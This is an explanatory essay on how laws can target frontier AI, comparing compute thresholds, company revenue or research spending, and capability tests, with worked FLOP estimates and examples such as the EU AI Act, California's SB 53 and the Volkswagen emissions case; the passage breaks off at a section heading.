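# Choosing Regulatory Targets for AI: What Can Be Written into Law and Checked

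## What makes a rule for AI workable

A regulatory target is the quantity, object or behaviour that a law uses to determine who has duties and whether they have met them. Income tax targets income, and building codes target materials and dimensions. Legislators have not settled on a target for artificial intelligence. They have tried or proposed several, including the amount of computation used to develop a model, the size of the company that trains it, what the model can do, the harm it might cause, and the safety plans and incident reports its developer writes. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability.

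If a law required only that AI be safe, a developer would not know what to test a model for, how long to test it, or which result should stop a release. An inspector would have no document to request and no measurement to repeat. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the wording "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. An inspector can check whether a company followed the protocol. But the protocol may go out of date quickly, and a company may follow it without making anything safer. Requirements can also be written at levels of detail between these two, and the right level can differ from one requirement to the next.

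### What there is to count

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat. Running the trained model is called inference, and it happens every time a chatbot answers a user.

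A model's training compute is the total amount of computation used to produce it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10²⁶.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability evaluation is meant to show what the trained model can do. Evaluators give it tasks, such as finding security holes in software, and score the results. Schuett and colleagues point out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, though some researchers dispute how often this happens. A developer may therefore know its compute budget exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

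### Trigger and duty

The trigger of a rule is the test that determines which models or developers the rule covers. The duty is what a covered developer must or must not do. The two can use quite different measures, though people often confuse them.

The EU AI Act separates the trigger for regulation from the duties it imposes. By default, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds a threshold. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, but does not have to reduce training compute. Critics can object to the trigger on the grounds that compute is a poor measure of danger, or to the duties on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate a model properly, but neither objection applies to both.

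*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and places more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it. Other fields have long used thresholds. The report gives the example of US law, which subjects banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets to heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve.

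The quantity a rule depends on has to exist before the developer must comply. A law can hardly impose rules about training data on a developer who learns only after release that the law applies. Someone other than the developer should also be able to check the quantity. If companies alone decide whether they are in scope, the result can be widespread "null compliance", as happened under earlier AI policy in New York.

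### Three tests that pull against each other

A workable rule must be clear, monitorable and of the correct breadth. A rule is clear if developers can tell, before they act, what it requires of them. It is monitorable to the extent that someone other than the developer can reliably tell whether the developer is complying. It has the correct breadth if it covers the people and conduct that pose the danger and no others. The same rule can be both over-broad, burdening harmless conduct, and under-inclusive, allowing dangerous conduct.

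A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. A limit on the size of a training data set would be clear, but Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may have no way to observe that size.

Improving a rule on one test often makes it worse on another. Every driver understands a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, and police can check it with a radar gun. But it penalises a careful driver doing 70 on a dry, empty road, and it permits 60 in fog. "Drive with reasonable care" has the right breadth almost by definition, since it names what the law is meant to ensure, but a driver and a police officer can disagree about whether a particular car was driven that way.

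Montana's daytime speed rule for cars once contained no number and only required drivers to go at a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all*, police arrested a cattle dealer three times, at 102, 117 and 121 miles an hour, and he appealed. The Montana Supreme Court ruled for him in *State v Stanko* (1998), holding that part of the statute void for vagueness under the state constitution's guarantee of due process. The 4–3 majority found that the phrase gave drivers no fair notice, as Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported. The state's attorney general then asked the legislature to set numerical limits.

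Montana later set a top speed limit of 75 mph. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who said the vague rule had made him drive more consciously than ever before, but once the limit was set he "treated 75 as a new minimum", whatever the weather. This is one man's anecdote, but it describes a real drawback of numerical limits, that people stop using the judgement the number replaces.

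### Rules, standards and the precision of words

Lawyers call the numerical limit a rule and "reasonable care" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to use, both for people working out how to behave and for officials deciding cases. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can work out at little cost what it means for them. Kaplow treats simplicity as a separate question, since a rule may be one line long or fill a tax code.

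Writing a rule seems worth the expense when many people face the same situation many times, as drivers do. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite, with few companies and models that differ from one year to the next. That favours standards, at least at first, and Schuett and colleagues agree. They recommend that policymakers start mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, urgently build up regulatory capacity, and move towards rules over time. They acknowledge that this assumes, among other things, that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules themselves. Readers who doubt that a thinly staffed agency can judge a frontier developer's practices at all have a reason to want more rules from the start.

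Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, divides precision into three qualities of a good rule. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort, and congruent if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

His worked example is the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose the policy is that pilots should stop flying once the risk of an accident, multiplied by its consequences, exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. A regulator could write this in several ways:

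- "No person may pilot a commercial airplane after his sixtieth birthday." This is as transparent as a rule can be, but it grounds healthy pilots and keeps some unfit younger ones in the air.
- Nobody may fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". This looks congruent, but different officials will read it differently.
- Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables. This may be objective and accurate, and it is laborious to apply.

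Adding exemptions to a clear rule, such as a ban on pilots over 60, does not help much. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots makes the rule vague again, and an exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but tests the wrong thing. In Diver's terms, a more transparent rule may only replace errors of misapplication, where officials misread vague words, with errors of misspecification, where the words are clear but set the wrong test.

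Clarity as defined above combines Diver's transparency and accessibility, and correct breadth is close to his congruence. Monitorability is separate because it depends on whether regulators can check the facts, not on how the rule is worded. An age limit for pilots is easy to monitor because their birth dates are on record, but much of what matters in AI happens on a company's own computers, where regulators cannot readily observe it.

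Diver also advises favouring transparency where harmful conduct is easy to conceal, and congruence where misclassification would do serious harm. Frontier AI appears to fit both descriptions, which makes it hard to choose between them. He notes that large bodies such as legislatures tend to prefer open-ended wording because it requires less agreement. A bill that uses a word like "reasonable" may therefore reflect a deliberate choice of a standard or a failure to agree on a number.

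### Prescribing the means, the outcome or the management

Besides deciding how precise a duty should be, regulators must choose which stage of a firm's activity it applies to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that activity into planning, acting and output, and match a form of regulation to each. At the planning stage, regulators can require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to manage them and, usually, carry it out. At the acting stage, they can prescribe the means, such as a particular filter on a chimney. At the output stage, they can prescribe the outcome, such as a maximum level of emissions, and let the firm decide how to achieve it.

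If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, a regulator can find a good method and require all of them to use it. If the regulator can measure the outcome cheaply and accurately, prescribing the outcome is generally better, because firms will look for the cheapest way to reach it. Where firms differ, technology keeps changing and outcomes are hard to measure, neither approach works, which is the argument for regulating management instead.

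Food safety is their clearest example. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. From 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the critical points where they could control those hazards, set a limit at each point, and keep records. Plants need no advance approval, but inspectors may review the plan and records and take their own samples. Chemical plants work under a similar regime, which US regulators developed after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people. The quantity of listed chemicals on site determines whether a plant is covered, and covered plants must analyze their hazards and write procedures, so here too the trigger and the duty concern different things.

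Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out whether the law must require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. In the model, C is the firm's cost of planning, and M is its gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after planning, so beforehand it relies on the expected value, E(M).

- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any law.
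- If E(M) is less than C but M would turn out positive, the firm never looks, though it would act if it did. Compelling the plan is enough. Massachusetts did this for toxic chemicals, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, with no obligation to do so.
- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the firm plans and then balks, and the law has to compel execution.
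- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the law has to compel both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the commonest case.

When the law compels firms only to carry out their plans, a firm expects to gain less from planning because it knows regulators will hold it to whatever it writes. It therefore plans less or hides what it found. An AI developer would face the same incentive under a law that only enforced the developer's own voluntary promises.

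Frontier AI looks like a candidate for regulating how firms manage risk, since its methods change quickly and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. But this will do little unless the regulator can make firms account for the public's interest in their plans and then follow them.

### When the measure becomes the target

Prescribing an outcome has a weakness even when the outcome is measurable. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy, something measurable that stands in for what a rule is about, is useful only while the two change together. Once money or legal permission depends on the proxy, people have a reason to change it without changing what it stands for.

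Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of passing a regulatory test without meeting the rule behind it. US law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, and regulators checked this with a laboratory test. The company installed software that turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving. According to the government's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected the test from the steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure, which tracked the parameters of the federal test procedure. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 carried such software.

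The public cared about the air beside the road, but regulators relied on a laboratory reading as a proxy. The emissions limit was sensible, but the reading failed to reflect emissions on the road because the test was standardised and known in advance. Those features also make a test clear and fair to the manufacturer, so here clarity worked against monitorability. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported that regulators uncovered the software after an independent analysis. In September 2015, a week after its first notice, EPA announced that it would add screening for such devices to its compliance checks. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and a further $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

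Rules for AI can be gamed in similar ways. A developer could stop a training run just below a compute threshold, or train a model on questions that resemble a known evaluation, without making the model any less dangerous.

### From inputs to harm

The things an AI rule could measure form a causal chain. Inputs such as computation, data and money produce a model with certain capabilities. How the company tests, secures and releases the model then determines how much damage those capabilities can do. Failures show up as incidents, some of which lead to harm.

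| Stage | What a law could measure | When the figure exists | What still lies between it and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, spending | Before training, as an estimate | Whether the model turns out capable, how the company guards it, who uses it |
| Capability | Scores on capability evaluations | Once there is a model to test | Safeguards and use |
| Conduct inside the company | Testing, security, adherence to a safety plan | During development and release | Whether a lapse leads to anything |
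| Incidents | Reports of serious failures | After something goes wrong | How far the damage spreads |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries, financial loss | After the damage | Nothing |

Measures at the top of the table are easy to count because computation runs on physical machines that somebody has to buy or rent, and developers budget for it beforehand. But each later stage adds something the early figure cannot capture. Schuett and colleagues describe compute as only a proxy for capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk.

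A compute trigger loses accuracy at each step from compute to dangerous ability to weak safeguards, and the losses multiply. Suppose the trigger covers ten models, eight of them have a dangerous ability, and half of those eight have weak safeguards. The trigger covers four models correctly and six unnecessarily. A trigger based on actual harm would avoid this excess, but it would cover none of the ten until the damage had happened, and a court would still have to establish which model had caused it. Incident reports, such as those California's SB 53 requires from frontier developers, come a little earlier, though still after a failure.

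A rule's trigger and the duty it imposes can use different measures, so a legislature does not have to choose a single place on the chain. Schuett and colleagues describe compute as an initial filter. Models above the threshold undergo an extensive risk assessment, which determines whether further requirements apply. The assessment can exempt models that turn out to be harmless, but dangerous models below the threshold never reach it. To catch these, the EU AI Act lets the regulator weigh other criteria, such as evaluation results and number of users, and lets a scientific panel alert it to models the threshold misses.

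## Training compute and company size as the test

Legislators have mostly used two triggers for frontier AI rules: the computation used to train a model and the size of the company that made it. The compute trigger came first, and much of the argument for a company-based trigger began as criticism of it.

### The case for counting compute

Supporters of the compute trigger rely above all on the claim that training compute loosely tracks danger. Prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm because it is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it and because more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concede that the link between compute and danger is also the most disputed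 part of their case.

Supporters of compute thresholds also make practical arguments. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from records of chip use, whereas data quality has many dimensions and tests of ability go out of date. Companies know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, so a regulator can impose duties during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can also see how much compute a customer used without seeing the design or the data, though how far that counts as verification is a separate question.

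Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test while barely changing the model, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same algorithms, it gets a weaker model. This argument depends on the algorithms staying the same, because better ones let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard that as natural progress, not evasion, but a regulator may not care much about the difference, since an equally able model ends up below the compute threshold either way.

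Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts university groups and most start-ups, but it will exempt fewer of them as compute gets cheaper. By their figures, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost roughly half that in 2026.

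Like Schuett and colleagues, Heim and Koessler want compute used only as a first filter. They argue that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Crossing a compute threshold can justify precautions, provided the developer may drop them if later tests show they were unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess its systemic risks but does not treat that number as proof that the platform is harmful.

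Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, writing from a legal perspective in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also want the threshold to trigger further scrutiny and to have a mechanism for updating it. They add that, without any new statute, a court deciding a negligence claim could treat a model's training compute as one sign of whether its developer should have foreseen the harm.

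### The figures in law

| Rule | Figure | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Company must notify the government, report how it secures the model and share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In application since August 2025 |
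| European Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Model probably counts as general-purpose | Not binding |
| European Commission guidelines, on modifiers | More than one-third of the original model's training compute | Whoever modified the model becomes a provider | Not binding |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Model counts as a frontier model, its maker as a frontier developer | In force since January 2026 |

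The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider. If it refuses, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that delays compliance while waiting for an answer risks being in breach.

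The lower figure is used first, to decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. The Act defines that term in words, such as "significant generality", that a small company would struggle to apply to itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore set the figure at the amount of compute that developers typically use to train a model of about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure does not decide the matter when it plainly gives the wrong result. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the figure and generates text, but it is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model below the figure can still qualify if it is broadly competent.

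Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule on modifiers applies only to companies that further train somebody else's model. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a modifier would need to use more than a third of that, 2 × 10²⁵, to become a provider. Modifiers who cannot find out the original figure use a fixed threshold instead, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model.

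Very few people who modify a model will come near these amounts. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. They also cite estimates that changes made after the main run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. So the one-third rule exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model, including the occasional person who makes it much more capable.

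### What goes into the total

Whether a model crosses a training compute threshold can depend on which computation counts. Training a language model starts with pre-training, a long run in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs to make them more likely. Developers also use computation for experiments that lead nowhere, and for running other models that write practice material, known as synthetic data, for the one in training.

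Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They reasoned that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that post-training used little compute and would be tedious to measure again for every adapted version. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, instead counts compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer makes after the original run.

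The argument that post-training uses too little compute to count is now weaker. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and add that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, without adopting its views. Heim is one of the four authors, and this time recommends counting post-training.

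Their general rule is to count any computation that directly updates the parameters of the final released model. In doubtful cases, they ask whether the computation produced training material that depends on the current state of that model. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10¹¹ FLOP. The search counts because the moves were tailored to the system's level of play at the time and would have been much less useful to another system. Leaving it out would remove more than 99% of the computation from the total.

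By the same test, compute used to generate reusable synthetic data does not count. Another developer could train on the same data, and an auditor would have trouble telling which model wrote it, or even whether a model did. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with recital 111. They would also exclude discarded runs, because they think failed experiments advance the field in general rather than one model. That seems generous to the developer, since a company may learn how to train its released model by running those experiments.

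An invented example shows how much it can matter which compute is counted. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, 2.5 × 10²⁵ on post-training, 10²⁵ on generating reusable synthetic data and 2 × 10²⁵ on runs it abandons.

| What the rule counts | Total | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
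| Everything, including abandoned runs | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

It is also unclear how to count the training compute of a model built from existing ones. Some models consist of several expert networks, only a few of which run on any given input. If a developer builds one out of ten existing models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, because joining models this way mostly pools abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, and say that regulators may have to start adding the components together if that happens.

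They also propose that developers need not track in detail operations that together make up less than a fifth of the total, unless the regulator asks. A developer that left nearly a fifth out of its count could report about 10²⁶ FLOP for a model whose true total was nearly 1.25 × 10²⁶.

### A worked estimate

Total training compute can be calculated in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

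Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 at the usual numerical precision. At 35% utilisation the cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A cluster performing about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. It would pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in a little over three days and the 10²³ threshold for a general-purpose model in about 48 minutes.

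Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs for an outsider to know. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models, so the resulting estimate can vary by a factor of three.

| Utilisation | FLOP after 33 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 58 |
| 35% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 33 |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 23 |
| 60% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 19 |

So for the same chips and the same month, the estimated training compute can be well below or well above the US figures, depending on the utilisation assumed. The estimate also depends on numerical precision. A chip's peak speed is typically about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so using the wrong speed puts the estimate out by a factor of about two.

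The second method estimates training compute from the model's design and the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, about 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more.

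Each method can be used to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. At 35% utilisation, those chips would need about 77 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for leading models. But across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators apply the threshold to their geometric mean.

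According to Mayer Brown (2025), the annex to the European Commission's guidelines accepts any method whose result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be within the permitted error when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the systemic-risk threshold. This margin matters to a developer that plans to stop just short of the threshold, but it will not matter for most models, because the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year and soon far exceed any fixed threshold.

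### Compute as a ceiling

Under all the rules above, a developer may exceed the compute threshold but then takes on duties. Some proposals for a pause or treaty would make the threshold a hard limit. *Taking Control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, calls for a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superhuman AI as an extinction threat, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

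A compute ceiling has some of the same advantages as a filter. Developers know before they start whether a planned run would exceed it, and they cannot simply train the same model with less compute. Regulators also don't have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, which supporters of a pause would consider the ceiling's main merit. They can argue that if nobody can predict the scale at which models become uncontrollable, a rule that depends on test results may take effect too late.

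But a compute ceiling breaks Heim and Koessler's rule that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties. When a filter covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, which may show that the model is harmless. A ceiling prevents the developer from training the model, so nobody learns whether it would have been harmless. An exemption for harmless models would need evidence that does not exist before training.

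The counting rules also matter more under a ban. Leaving out discarded runs, or counting only the largest component of a combined model, does little harm when crossing the threshold only triggers an assessment. Under a ban, each exclusion would let developers train a bigger model legally, and they would have a strong incentive to find it. Algorithmic progress causes a similar problem. A fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year, so the authorities would have to keep lowering it to hold capability constant.

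A lower limit also means that smaller clusters matter. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours, and 1,000 chips reach it in 33 days. Inspectors looking only for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could concentrate on the few companies with enormous data centres, but to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ they would also have to track every organisation with a thousand modern chips.

### Regulating the company instead

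In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems rather than individual models. The law would cover a company based on company characteristics such as annual spending on AI research, and the duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that disputes over how to count compute will multiply. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier saved version, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If models come to learn continuously after release, the law would need a boundary between training and use that may not exist in practice. They also imagine a company using a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then training a successor that falls below the threshold. Someone would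 have to decide whether the successor is covered because its predecessor was. They think such questions can be answered, but they worry that several answers are reasonable and that American states may choose different ones, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. They also doubt that compute still tracks ability as well as it did.

Another part of the argument is that some dangers do not come from any particular model, which would be true even if compute tracked ability perfectly. A company may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It may fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or it may quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch such problems. Models that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, such as a highly capable general agent working with a weaker model that can provide information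 about biological weapons.

Regulating the company also makes some duties easier to write. A law that requires disclosure whenever a developer releases a new model must define "new", because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain existing models. A strict definition would require a report for every small adjustment. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a rule that doesn't depend on that definition. The company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities it has found in any of its systems, and also before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

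Frontier AI has been compared with banking. American law regulates many financial institutions according to their size and other characteristics, because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are regulated product by product, since what a manufacturer does after shipping a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. AI services seem closer to the banking case, because the developer keeps running and changing them after release. The comparison works less well for models whose parameters the developer has published, since anyone can then run a copy without the developer.

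A law could combine the two approaches by covering any company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and regulating that company's security and internal governance, including matters unrelated to the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, although it brings back the problems of counting compute.

### Revenue or research spending

SB 53 combines tests of training compute and company size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, apply only to large frontier developers.

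Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using research spending rather than revenue as the test. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a transparency law in July 2025 and suggested possible thresholds of annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year.

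Revenue identifies companies that have customers and can probably afford compliance staff, while spending identifies companies that are trying to build something, which is more closely tied to the danger. A start-up with billions from investors can train a frontier model before it has any revenue. Under SB 53, it would be a frontier developer with the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

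The table applies three tests to four invented companies.

| Company | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53's "large" developer | $1 billion on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no revenue, spending $1.5 billion this year, largest model 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue, $600 million on AI research, largest model 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
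| AI company with $3 billion in revenue, $2 billion on AI research, largest model 6 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient developer with $300 million in revenue, $200 million on AI research, largest model 4 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The third company is the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. It does a lot of frontier research but no single enormous training run. All three tests miss the fourth company, however capable its models are.

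Those who favour a revenue test can defend the gap for newcomers as deliberate. The test is meant to keep new companies from having to hire lawyers before they have customers, and SB 53 does not exempt them altogether. This is a reasonable argument for lighter paperwork but a weaker one for lighter safety duties, because a model's capabilities do not depend on its developer's revenue in the previous year.

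A spending test has its own measurement problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition counts work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, and accountants could disagree about whether that includes a recommendation system for an online shop. They could also disagree about how to count chips that a company buys in one year and uses for several, or computing time that a government provides for free. Counting planned spending covers new companies early, but it relies on budgets they write themselves. As with compute, most of these problems matter only near the threshold. If, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate, some five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, a high threshold will usually separate them from other companies however accountants settle the details.

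A company could also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Banking regulators check whether companies are under common control, labour law tests whether nominally separate firms operate as one enterprise, and courts sometimes disregard a corporate shell. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such an attempt to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

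Ball and Ramakrishnan find under-inclusion harder to answer. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law about the largest companies will not reach many of the people who could misuse them. Compute thresholds have the same problem, though in the EU the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own and would still need rules. For everyone else, they consider two responses. They think strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They support heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They write that they have no very good answer on how to regulate the developers behind the frontier.

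## Model capability as the test

The efficient developer in the last example escapes compute, revenue and spending tests, however capable its model is. A capability threshold would cover it by setting a level of model ability at which duties begin or development must stop.

### The case for regulating ability

A model's skill at finding security holes helps someone break into a power company's network, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Capability is one step closer to harm than compute is, so a rule based on capability relies on one less inference that could be wrong. Measuring capabilities also helps show which safeguards a model needs, which a FLOP count cannot do. If a model is good at biology and poor at hacking, its developer can concentrate on preventing biological misuse.

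A threshold based on capability also stays relevant as training comes to require less compute. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to train a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. Training a model with the same skill would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027, which is below the US threshold, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029, which is below the EU's. A rule based on the skill would cover the model in all of those years without amendment. It would not cover a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train but had no dangerous skills.

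Nobody can measure a model's ability before the model exists, and the tests that measure it afterwards are not very reliable. Many proposals therefore use compute to decide which models are covered and base the duties on capability. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four areas to test: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those risks. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs that power with safeguards against officials misusing it.

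Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a similar arrangement in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that their bill would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Under both plans, a developer efficient enough to stay below the threshold would still avoid testing.

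### Levels in company frameworks

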